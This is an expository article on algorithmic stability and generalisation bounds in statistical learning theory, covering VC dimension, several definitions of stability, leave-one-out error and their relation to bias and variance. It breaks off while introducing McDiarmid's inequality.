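# Algorithmic stability, generalisation bounds, and their relation to bias and variance

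## Why training error misleads, and two ways to correct for it

A predictor's performance on the data that produced it is a poor guide to its performance on new data. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also hold for new cases, offers two ways to correct for this. The older method measures how many different predictors the learning algorithm could have produced. The other measures the algorithm's stability, which is the degree to which its output stays the same when one item of its training data changes. Devroye, Rogers and Wagner proved the first stability results in the 1970s, and *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) made stability into a general method for bounding a learned predictor's error on new data.

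### Ten points and a curve

In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, Bishop (2006) fits polynomials by least squares to recover the curve sin(2πx) from ten points, evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = 1, with a little random noise added. A constant and a straight line both do badly, while a cubic comes close to the true curve. A polynomial of order nine has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass through all ten exactly. But it swings wildly between the points, and its coefficients alternate in sign and reach about a million in size. Its error is zero on the ten points but very large on a hundred fresh points from the same source.

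The ten points are the training sample, S, and n is the number of examples in it. A learning algorithm A takes S and returns a predictor A(S), here a polynomial. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake: the squared distance between curve and target, say, or, for a classifier, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The theory assumes that training examples and future examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Every predictor f then has a risk, which is its expected loss on a new draw z, and an empirical risk, which is its average loss on the sample:

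$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\ell(f,z), \qquad R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,z_i).$$

The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest risk attainable, either within some class of predictors or by any predictor at all. A small gap does not imply a small excess risk. Bishop's constant fit has about the same error on new points as on the training points, so its gap is modest, but it fits the sine curve badly.

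All four of Bishop's fits use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a predictor with the lowest empirical risk in a fixed class. The trouble with the ninth-order fit comes from this selection. For a predictor fixed before the data arrive, empirical risk is an ordinary sample average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from its mean. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi's *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* states that, for such a classifier, empirical and true risk differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of error.

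The inequality does not cover A(S), because the algorithm chose it using the same data. In an extreme case given by Bousquet and colleagues, the set of all possible classifiers includes one that labels every training point correctly and every other point wrongly. If the labels are free of noise and the inputs vary continuously, its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1.

The obvious remedy is to keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, since the held-out examples weren't used to choose the predictor. Bishop objects that this often wastes valuable training data. A held-out score also evaluates only one predictor and gives no reason to expect the same algorithm to do well on another training set. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds on the gap between training error and expected loss that they can state before seeing the data.

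### Bounding the gap for every predictor at once

Nobody knows in advance which predictor the algorithm will return. The capacity route deals with this by bounding the largest gap over the whole class F from which the predictor comes. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for a large enough sample and with high probability, every predictor in it has an empirical risk within ε of its risk, whatever the distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee, and derives from it a justification for ERM in one line. Let f̂ be the predictor that ERM returns and f* the one with the lowest risk in the class. Then

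$$R(\hat f)\;\le\; R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat f)+\varepsilon\;\le\; R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f^{*})+\varepsilon\;\le\; R(f^{*})+2\varepsilon .$$

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk. The excess risk of ERM within the class is therefore at most 2ε.

The required ε depends on the class. Hoeffding's inequality can fail on different samples for each of N predictors, and the probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Allowing each predictor a failure probability of δ/N keeps this sum to at most δ, and the bound on the gap becomes √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n). The bound grows slowly with N because it depends only on ln N. For a million classifiers, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 as before, it is 0.029, about twice the figure for a single classifier.

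Most classes of interest are infinite. For these, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labellings that the predictors can produce on n points, instead of the predictors themselves. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three because they can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. VC dimension is one measure of a class's capacity, or richness, and it need not correspond to the number of parameters. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a class that labels x by the sign of sin(αx) and has infinite VC dimension, although α is its only parameter.

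Up to n = d the number of labellings can grow as 2ⁿ. Beyond that it is at most (en/d)^d, which is only polynomial in n. With this number in place of N, Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, obtains for classifiers and any n ≥ d

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f)\big)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\Big(1+\ln\frac{n}{d}\Big)} .$$

For 10,000 training examples the right-hand side takes these values:

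| VC dimension d | Bound on the expected largest gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 1.02 |

The gap between two error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound in the last row holds trivially. The bound depends only on the ratio d/n, and it exceeds 1 when d is more than about 19% of n. Burges uses a version with different constants that holds with 95% probability. At the same sample size, that version becomes trivial when the VC dimension exceeds 0.37n, or 3,700.

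Better constants would move the threshold but could not remove it. Suppose a class shatters some set of 2n points, and the distribution is uniform over them. For any sample of n examples, some predictor in the class is right on every point in the sample and wrong on all the others, so its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is at least one half. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class is therefore at least one half, and any valid upper bound on that gap must be at least one half too.

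This matters in practice because the capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that modern deep networks predict well even though they belong to classes so large that the bounds are vacuous. The bounds are also vacuous for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. It fits any set of labels on distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite. Burges calls it a "cautionary tale" because it can still perform well.

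### Bounding the gap for the predictor the algorithm returns

Bousquet and Elisseeff start from a comparison of two probabilities. The first is the one they want to bound:

$$\Pr_{S}\Big(\big|R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))-R(A(S))\big|>\varepsilon\Big).$$

The second is the one that learning theory usually studies:

$$\Pr_{S}\Big(\sup_{f\in F}\big|R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f)-R(f)\big|>\varepsilon\Big).$$

Since A(S) belongs to F, its gap never exceeds the supremum, and the first probability is never larger than the second. Any upper bound on the second therefore also bounds the first, but the first can be small when the second is close to 1. In the example with 2n shattered points, the supremum is at least one half for every sample because F contains a predictor that is right on the sample and wrong everywhere else. There is no reason for a sensible algorithm to return that predictor. Bousquet and Elisseeff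 add that, in practice, an algorithm may leave much of the class unexplored, and that sometimes nobody can describe the class well enough to measure it.

The algorithm's sensitivity to its data takes the place of capacity in the argument. The loss of A(S) at one of its training points is an unreliable guide to its loss at a new point, because the training point helped to shape the predictor. Suppose we replace that point with a fresh draw and train again. If the predictor hardly changes, its loss at the old point hardly changes either, even though the old point is no longer in the training set. The original loss at that point was therefore close to the loss at a new point.

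Bishop's polynomials show how much sensitivity to a single target can differ. A constant fitted by least squares is the average of the ten targets, so moving one target by t moves the fitted line by t/10. The ninth-order polynomial passes through every target, so it moves by the full t at that point and can move even more elsewhere. By the standard interpolation formula, when the fifth target moves, the curve halfway between the first two points moves about 3.3 times as far.

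Sensitivity also depends on the algorithm, not only on the class. Bishop refits the ninth-order polynomial with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, weighted by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. All ten coefficients remain free, so the candidates are the same as before, but the largest coefficient falls in size from about a million to about 92, and the curve comes much closer to the sine. A defender of the capacity approach can fairly reply that the penalty confines the search to a smaller class, the polynomials with small coefficients, and that we should measure the capacity of that class instead. This reply does not apply to nearest neighbours. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) conclude that uniform convergence "simply cannot work" there, because the class has unbounded complexity. They argue more generally that stability is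 a property of a learning rule, not of a class of hypotheses.

Stability considerably extends where generalisation bounds can be applied. Bousquet and Elisseeff, in an earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, stress that their bounds depend on how the algorithm searches the space of predictors and involve no measure of that space's complexity. The drawback is that each algorithm needs its own analysis, whereas a VC bound, once proved for a class, covers every algorithm that returns members of it. Like a VC bound, a stability bound limits only the gap between training error and true error, so an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function is perfectly stable but may be useless.

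The comparison between a point inside the sample and the same point outside it also suggests another way to estimate risk from the training data. Write S\i for the sample without its i-th example. The leave-one-out error is the average loss at each training point of the predictor trained without that point:

$$R_{\mathrm{loo}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(A(S^{\setminus i}),z_i\big).$$

For Bishop's data, this means fitting ten curves, each to nine of the points, and measuring each curve's error at the point left out. This uses every example for both training and testing, but requires n extra rounds of training. The ninth-order polynomial fails this test completely. Nine points do not determine ten coefficients, so a ninth-order polynomial can fit the nine points exactly and still take any value at the omitted point. The empirical risk of zero therefore carried no information about the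 omitted point.

### Low variance and high stability

Statisticians described fits like Bishop's polynomials in terms of bias and variance long before anyone used stability to bound the generalisation gap. In the informal usage of the review *Machine Learning* (2025), bias is error from wrong assumptions in the model, and variance is error from sensitivity to chance fluctuations in the training data. The constant fit has high bias and low variance, and the ninth-order fit has the reverse. The common intuition is that a richer class of models contains better approximations to the truth but makes the best of them harder to find from limited data, so error on new data first falls and then rises as the class grows. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats this U-shaped curve as the classical picture and double descent, in which the error of very large models falls a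 second time, as a striking departure from it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff begin their survey of earlier work with the same tradeoff between bias and variance, and say in a footnote that they deliberately don't define either term precisely. Loosely, they take bias to be the lowest error attainable and variance to be how far the typical error lies above it, which makes variance an amount of avoidable error. This is close to a standard split of excess risk that Bousquet and colleagues describe in their tutorial. The approximation error is the risk of the best predictor in the class minus the lowest risk of any predictor. The estimation error is the risk of the learned predictor minus that of the best in the class.

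Bousquet and Elisseeff use "variance" in a different sense in their next paragraph, where they call it generally accepted that "a low variance (or a high stability in our terminology)" is desirable in a learning algorithm. Variance as the footnote describes it can't be equated with stability in this way. Suppose the class is the ninth-order polynomials and an algorithm returns the zero function whatever the data. The algorithm is perfectly stable, but its typical error is far above the best in the class, so its variance in the footnote's sense is large. This doesn't affect the paper's theorems, since none of them depends on the footnote, which is openly loose.

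If variance is used informally to mean sensitivity to the training data, equating low variance with high stability is much more plausible, and the constant and ninth-order fits are both consistent with it. But stability concerns the effect of replacing one example, in the strongest versions for the worst possible sample, whereas variance concerns the effect of replacing all n examples at once, averaged over random samples. The effects of many small changes might cancel or accumulate, and an algorithm that behaves well on average might still react strongly to a rare sample. This leaves open whether low variance and high stability are the same property and, if not, whether either implies the other.

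## Ways to measure how much one example matters

Whether low variance and high stability coincide depends on the definition of stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the many definitions in the literature to a few choices. A definition may compare the predictor trained on the full sample with one trained after removing an example or replacing it with another. It may measure the change in loss at a new point, at the altered training point or at the worst possible point, or the change in risk. It may bound this change on average over random samples, for all but a few samples, or for every sample. Depending on these choices, the same simple rule can be perfectly stable or as unstable as possible.

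As before, S\i is the sample without its i-th example zᵢ. S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample with zᵢ replaced by a fresh draw z′ᵢ. The definitions below assume that the algorithm's output doesn't depend on the order of its examples, so the averages are the same for every i.

### Removing an example

The earliest results concerned the leave-one-out error. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, bounded its mean squared distance from the true error for rules that classify a point using only its k nearest training points. Their argument relied on the fact that such a rule rarely changes its answer when one example disappears. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules*, developed the idea further, and Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out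 Cross-Validation*, named it hypothesis stability. In the form that Bousquet and Elisseeff use, it is

$$\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}}=\mathbb{E}_{S,z}\,\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)\big| ,$$

where z is a new draw, outside both training sets. Kearns and Ron's own version uses a probability instead of an average: removing an example must rarely yield a classifier that disagrees with the original on more than a small share of inputs.

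Bousquet and Elisseeff added a variant, pointwise hypothesis stability, which measures the change at the removed example itself:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{pt}}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\big|\ell(A(S),z_i)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z_i)\big| .$$

The formulas look almost alike, but here one of the two predictors has trained on the test point and the other has not.

Kearns and Ron thought hypothesis stability too demanding for many algorithms. Suppose that two very different classifiers have almost the same risk, and that an algorithm picks whichever makes fewer training errors. One more example can tip the choice from one to the other. If each is wrong on 20% of inputs, they may disagree on as many as 40%, yet the risk hardly moves. Kearns and Ron therefore introduced error stability, which concerns only the change in risk:

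$$\beta_{\mathrm{err}}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\big|R(A(S))-R(A(S^{\setminus i}))\big| .$$

Their version holds with high probability, while Bousquet and Elisseeff's holds for every sample. The average given here is easier to compare with the other definitions.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main contribution was a much stronger requirement, uniform stability, which replaces every average with a worst case:

$$\beta=\sup_{S,\,i,\,z}\,\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)\big| .$$

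They call an algorithm stable when β falls in proportion to 1/n. An algorithm that predicts the average of its training targets has this property. If the targets lie between 0 and 1, removing yᵢ shifts the average by the difference between yᵢ and the mean of the other targets, divided by n. That shift is at most 1/n, so β = 1/n when the loss is the absolute error.

### Replacing an example

Many later papers define uniform stability by replacement instead, which keeps the sample size fixed:

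$$\gamma=\sup_{S,\,i,\,z_i',\,z}\,\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big| .$$

Replacing an example amounts to removing the old one and then adding the new one. The samples S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ both become S\i when they lose their i-th example, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|\le\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)\big|+\big|\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|\le 2\beta ,$$

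and hence γ ≤ 2β. The factor of two is sometimes unnecessary. For the average of targets between 0 and 1, replacing one target also moves the prediction by at most 1/n, so γ and β are equal.

There is no inequality in the other direction. Consider an algorithm that predicts 0 for every input when n is even and 1 when n is odd. Replacing an example never changes its output, so γ = 0, but removing one always does, so β = 1 under 0-1 loss. This contrived example shows why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that removal and replacement conditions are in general incomparable.

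The weakest replacement condition is on-average stability, which concerns the change in loss at zᵢ when a fresh example takes its place:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\ell(A(S),z_i)\big] .$$

The expectation contains no absolute value, so increases and decreases can cancel. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this average as an exact characterisation of the expected generalisation gap that can be hard to work with. Uniform stability bounds this average from above, and many algorithms are uniformly stable.

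### Which definitions imply which

A worst case is at least as large as an average, so hypothesis, pointwise and error stability can't exceed β, and the absolute value of on-average stability can't exceed γ. Hypothesis stability also implies error stability, because the change in average loss is never larger than the average size of the change in loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff state this implication too, but it fails for their version of error stability. Their version must hold for every sample, and an algorithm could be unstable on a sample of probability zero without affecting any average.

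On-average stability needs two of the removal conditions together. Compare A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) with A(S\i), then A(S\i) with A(S), each time at the point zᵢ. In the first comparison zᵢ is new to both predictors, so the average change is at most β_hyp. In the second, only A(S) has trained on it, and the average change is at most β_pt. Therefore

$$|\gamma_{\mathrm{avg}}|\le\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}}+\beta_{\mathrm{pt}} .$$

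Bousquet and Elisseeff use the same two steps in their proof, but they bound both by pointwise stability and get 2β_pt. This appears to be a mistake, and a contrived rule gives a counterexample. Let the inputs be continuous and every true label 0. The rule labels each new input 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even, and gives each training input the opposite label. If xᵢ is removed from the sample, it becomes a new input for a sample of n − 1, so its label stays the same and β_pt = 0. But when n is odd, the rule is right on every training point and wrong everywhere else. Adding β_hyp, which is 1 here, corrects the bound.

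### A rule that memorises its data

A less contrived rule separates most of the definitions at once. Let the inputs be continuous, so that no value occurs twice, and let each label be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The memorising rule stores the sample and returns the stored label for any input it has seen and 0 for any other. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2013; first presented in 2002) uses a version of this rule to show that error stability doesn't guarantee a small generalisation gap.

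The memorising rule makes no mistakes on its training data. On new data it always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1, and its risk is p. If p = 0.3, its risk is 30%, however large the sample.

A new input differs from every stored input with probability 1, so the rule outputs 0 with or without zᵢ, and β_hyp = 0. The risk stays at p, so β_err = 0 as well. At xᵢ, however, removing zᵢ changes the output from yᵢ to 0. The loss there rises from 0 to 1 if yᵢ = 1 and stays at 0 otherwise, so β_pt = p. Replacing zᵢ has the same effect at that point, so on-average stability is also p, which equals the gap. Uniform stability is 1 because it measures the worst case, a stored input with label 1.

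The leave-one-out error is a good estimate here, although the training error is useless. With zᵢ removed, the rule predicts 0 at xᵢ, so the leave-one-out error is the fraction of training labels equal to 1. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.014 for p = 0.3 and n = 1,000. Hypothesis stability suits this estimate because each left-out point is absent from the training data of the predictor that classifies it. Training error depends on the predictor's outputs at its own training points, which hypothesis stability does not cover.

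The rule is also relevant to the relation between stability and variance. For any input x fixed in advance, with probability 1 no training input equals x, so the rule predicts 0 there. The prediction at x therefore has zero variance, but the gap between training error and true error is p.

### Cancellation and rare samples

Kearns and Ron construct an algorithm for which error stability is even less informative. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, all equally likely, where N is even, and the true label is always 0. The algorithm adds up its training inputs to get a total t, then labels x as 1 if the remainder of t + x divided by N is less than N/2, and as 0 otherwise. Every t gives a risk of exactly one half, so error stability is perfect. But removing xᵢ changes the total to t − xᵢ, so the label of xᵢ depends on (t − xᵢ) + xᵢ = t. All n left-out points therefore receive the same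 label, and the leave-one-out error is always 0 or 1.

On-average stability is also zero for this rule when n is at least 2. A training input and a new input are equally likely to get the label 1, so the expected gap is zero, even though removing an example changes the label of a random input half the time.

An algorithm can fail a worst-case definition of stability because of samples that rarely occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take an example from Kutin and Niyogi in which the data are zeros and ones and ERM predicts whichever is more common. Removing one observation can reverse the prediction only if the count is nearly tied. For 101 flips of a fair coin, with ties going to 1, removing one flip at random reverses the prediction about 4% of the time, and this probability falls roughly as 1/√n. Uniform stability is still 1 for every n, because a nearly tied sample always exists.

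The table compares the three rules. Each loss is 0-1 loss, and smaller values mean greater stability.

| | Memorising rule, p = 0.3 | Majority of 101 fair flips | Kearns and Ron's sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Error stability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-average stability | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uniform stability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

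Kutin and Niyogi looked for conditions that allow rare bad samples but still control the generalisation gap. Their first attempt, weak hypothesis stability, limits the change in loss at every point z for all but a fraction δ of samples and replacements. ERM over a finite class satisfies this condition when a single classifier has the lowest risk. The condition can fail even for thresholds on a line. Suppose the algorithm puts its threshold between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Changing any example then moves the threshold slightly, which changes the predicted labels of the few inputs it crosses. For almost every sample, the largest change in 0-1 loss is therefore 1, although the risk barely changes.

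They settled on training stability, which ignores what happens at most inputs and has two requirements. Cross-validation stability limits the change in loss at a fresh point u when u replaces a training example. Overlap stability limits the change in average loss on the n − 1 examples that the old and new samples share. Both limits must hold for all but a fraction δ of samples and replacements. The threshold algorithm meets both requirements, because it can err at u only if u falls between the two examples on either side of the true threshold, which becomes rare as n grows. The memorising rule has perfect overlap stability, since it makes no errors on the shared examples, but it fails cross-validation stability whenever u has the label 1.

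Theorists still adjust these choices to suit the problem. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) define an intermediate version of stability that averages over training samples but still takes the worst replacement and the worst test point. They also define stability for a single observed dataset, partly because uniform stability is usually intractable to compute for deep networks.

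### Classification and the margin

Every cell of the last row is 1 because of the 0-1 loss. The loss at a point either stays the same or changes by exactly 1, so the largest change is 0 or 1. If it is 0, replacing one example never alters a prediction. Any sample can be turned into any other by replacing its examples one at a time, so the algorithm must return the same classifier for all data. An algorithm that learns from its data therefore has a largest change of 1 and cannot be uniformly stable under 0-1 loss.

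Bousquet and Elisseeff's remedy applies to classifiers that compute a real number f(x) and predict its sign, with labels y = ±1. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, work this way. The product yf(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size indicates how far the output is from changing sign. For a chosen margin ρ > 0, the margin loss is

$$\ell_\rho(f,z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } yf(x)\le 0,\\ 1-yf(x)/\rho & \text{if } 0\le yf(x)\le\rho,\\ 0 & \text{if } yf(x)\ge\rho.\end{cases}$$

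The margin loss falls from 1 to 0 along a straight line of slope −1/ρ, so if removing an example changes the output by at most β at every input, it changes the margin loss by at most β/ρ. For example, if ρ = 0.2 and the output at a point with y = 1 moves from 0.004 to −0.004, the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, but the margin loss rises only from 0.98 to 1.

The margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so any upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the probability of a wrong label. However, the training error is higher under the margin loss, because correct predictions with outputs near zero count as partial mistakes. A larger ρ reduces β/ρ but causes more correct predictions to be counted this way. Rescaling f does not help, because multiplying every output by ten also multiplies β by ten, and ρ must then grow tenfold to keep the training error the same.

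Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledge that smoothing error counts was not new, and cite Lugosi and Pawlak (1994). Smoothing also works only if the real-valued output is stable. For the memorising rule, the output at a stored point jumps from one label to the other, and no useful choice of ρ makes that jump small.

### Stronger requirements

All these definitions concern losses or risks, so they permit large changes in the predictor that don't affect its performance. *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity* (Liu, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) instead limits the change in the predictor itself. Its predictors are linear, meaning they multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. An algorithm has uniform argument stability α if replacing one example never moves the weight vector by more than α. Suppose inputs have length at most B, and changing a prediction by some amount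 changes the loss by at most L times as much. Replacing one example then moves the prediction at any input by at most Bα and the loss by at most LBα, so γ ≤ LBα. A small γ doesn't guarantee a small α, because the weight of a feature that is always zero can change freely without altering any prediction.

Differential privacy is a stronger requirement of a different kind. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It applies to algorithms that make random choices, and limits how much one record can alter the probabilities of their outputs. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

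$$\Pr\big(A(S)\in E\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big(A(S')\in E\big) .$$

This implies uniform stability once we average the loss over the algorithm's random choices. For a loss between 0 and M, the expected loss at z is the integral from 0 to M of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Replacing S′ with S multiplies each of these probabilities, and therefore the expected loss, by at most e^ε. The two expected losses therefore differ by at most M(1 − e^(−ε)), which is 0.095M for ε = 0.1 and close to Mε when ε is small.

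Uniform stability does not imply privacy. The average of n targets between 0 and 1 has γ = 1/n, but if two samples differ in one target, anyone who sees the exact average can tell them apart with certainty. Therefore, no finite ε satisfies the definition unless the algorithm adds noise.

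## From stability to a bound on the generalisation gap

The proof that on-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap only requires swapping the names of two examples. To bound the gap on a single sample, we also need to know how far the gap can be from its expected value.

### Exchanging two names

The fresh draw z′ᵢ is independent of the sample S, so the average loss of A(S) at z′ᵢ is the average risk:

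$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\,\ell(A(S),z_i') .$$

Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names throughout the right-hand side leaves its value unchanged. The sample S becomes S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the test point becomes zᵢ:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i) .$$

The empirical risk is an average of n losses. Since the order of the examples doesn't matter to the algorithm, all n have the same expectation, and

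$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))=\mathbb{E}_S\,\ell(A(S),z_i) .$$

Subtracting the last line from the one before gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S))-R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\ell(A(S),z_i)\big]=\gamma_{\mathrm{avg}} .$$

This is an equality, so on-average stability is both necessary and sufficient for a small expected gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that if either quantity shrinks at some rate as n grows, the other shrinks at the same rate. The result holds for any class of predictors. Uniform stability limits the change in loss at every point, so the expected gap is at most γ.

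We can check this result with the majority rule for 101 fair coin flips. Its true error is 50% whichever side it predicts, but its training error averages about 46% because it always predicts the side that came up more often. The difference is about 0.04, which matches the on-average stability found earlier.

The same reasoning applies to the leave-one-out error. The predictor A(S\i) has never seen zᵢ, so its expected loss there is simply its expected risk:

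$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{\mathrm{loo}}=\mathbb{E}_S\,R(A(S^{\setminus i})) .$$

The leave-one-out error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk after training on n − 1 examples, and it is usually a nearly unbiased estimate of the risk after training on n. Suppose an algorithm predicts the average of n targets with variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. Its expected training error is σ²(1 − 1/n), its expected risk is σ²(1 + 1/n), and its expected leave-one-out error is σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)). For ten targets these are 0.90σ², 1.10σ² and 1.11σ². On average, the training error underestimates the risk by 0.20σ², and the leave-one-out error overestimates it by about 0.01σ².

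### From the average to a single sample

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong on every sample. The leave-one-out error of Kearns and Ron's sum rule is always either one half above or one half below the risk, and these differences cancel in expectation.

Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, call the mean of the gap its bias and the spread around that mean its variance. These terms describe an estimate of risk rather than the learned predictions. They write that the leave-one-out error has a small bias but in general a large variance, while training error is believed to have a large bias and a small variance.

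Markov's inequality is the simplest way to get from an average to a probability. It states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t. But Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that the generalisation gap can be negative, so a bound on its mean is not enough to apply the inequality.

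ERM is an exception, because its gap is rarely far below zero. Let f* be the predictor with the lowest risk in the class. ERM's predictor has a risk at least as high as that of f* and an empirical risk at least as low, so its gap is at least R(f*) − R_emp(f*). Since f* doesn't depend on the sample, this difference is ordinary sampling error, with a standard deviation of at most M/(2√n). The mean absolute gap is therefore at most γ_avg + M/(2√n), and Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a large gap. Rakhlin and colleagues use this argument to show that, for ERM, on-average stability tends to zero exactly when the gap tends to zero in probability.

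Other algorithms need a bound on the average squared gap, where positive and negative values can't cancel. Bousquet and Elisseeff extended a lemma of Devroye and Wagner to obtain two such bounds, for losses between 0 and M:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,(R-R_{\mathrm{emp}})^2\le\frac{M^2}{2n}+3M\,\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\big|\ell(A(S),z_i)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)\big| ,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,(R-R_{\mathrm{loo}})^2\le\frac{M^2}{2n}+3M\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}} .$$

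Expanding the square gives expected products of two losses. Renaming examples, as before, makes these products differ only in whether a test point belongs to the training set. Each of the three differences is at most M times a stability term. The term M²/2n comes from the random choice of sample, and a term of this order remains even for an algorithm whose output does not depend on its data.

Hypothesis stability is enough for the second bound because, as with the memorising rule, leave-one-out error is measured only on points the predictor was not trained on. The first bound also requires comparing the loss at a point when it is in the training sample with the loss at the same point when it is not.

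To get a probability, Bousquet and Elisseeff apply Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity X is at least ε with probability at most E[X²]/ε². Setting this probability to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\le R_{\mathrm{loo}}+\sqrt{\frac{M^2+6Mn\,\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}}}{2n\delta}} .$$

Their bound for training error has the same form, with 12Mnβ_pt in place of 6Mnβ_hyp. This version is wrong as printed, because it relies on the mistaken step described earlier, and the same contrived rule refutes it. For n = 10,001 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound puts the rule's risk within 0.032 of its training error, but the two differ by 1. Including hypothesis stability repairs the result:

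$$R\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}+\sqrt{\frac{M^2+6Mn(\beta_{\mathrm{hyp}}+\beta_{\mathrm{pt}})}{2n\delta}} .$$

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, credited Poggio and colleagues with finding the mistake but repaired it differently. They redefined pointwise hypothesis stability in terms of replacing a training example, so that both predictors train on the same number of examples. The quantity this definition bounds is exactly the expectation in the bound on the squared gap, so no conversion is needed.

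For the memorising rule with 30% of labels equal to 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first bound puts the risk at most 0.1 above the leave-one-out error. The bound for training error limits the gap between risk and training error only to 4.2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, though no valid bound could be below the true gap of 0.3.

Chebyshev's inequality also makes the bounds grow as 1/√δ, so reducing the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.1% makes them about seven times as large. Elisseeff and colleagues point out that this matters when comparing Q algorithms on the same data. For all Q bounds to hold together, each can have a failure probability of only δ/Q, so the bounds grow by a factor of √Q, which is ten when someone tries 100 settings of an algorithm.

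### McDiarmid's inequality

Rakhlin's thesis, *Applications of Empirical Processes in Learning* (2006), derives several such inequalities by applying Markov's inequality to an increasing function of the quantity of interest. Squaring the deviation from the mean gives Chebyshev's inequality. An exponential function gives probability bounds that fall much faster, but requires knowing more about how large the deviations can be.

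McDiarmid's inequality (1989) obtains that information from a worst-case limit on the effect of each example. Let F be any function of n independent draws, and suppose that replacing the i-th draw never changes F by more than cᵢ, whatever the other draws are. Then

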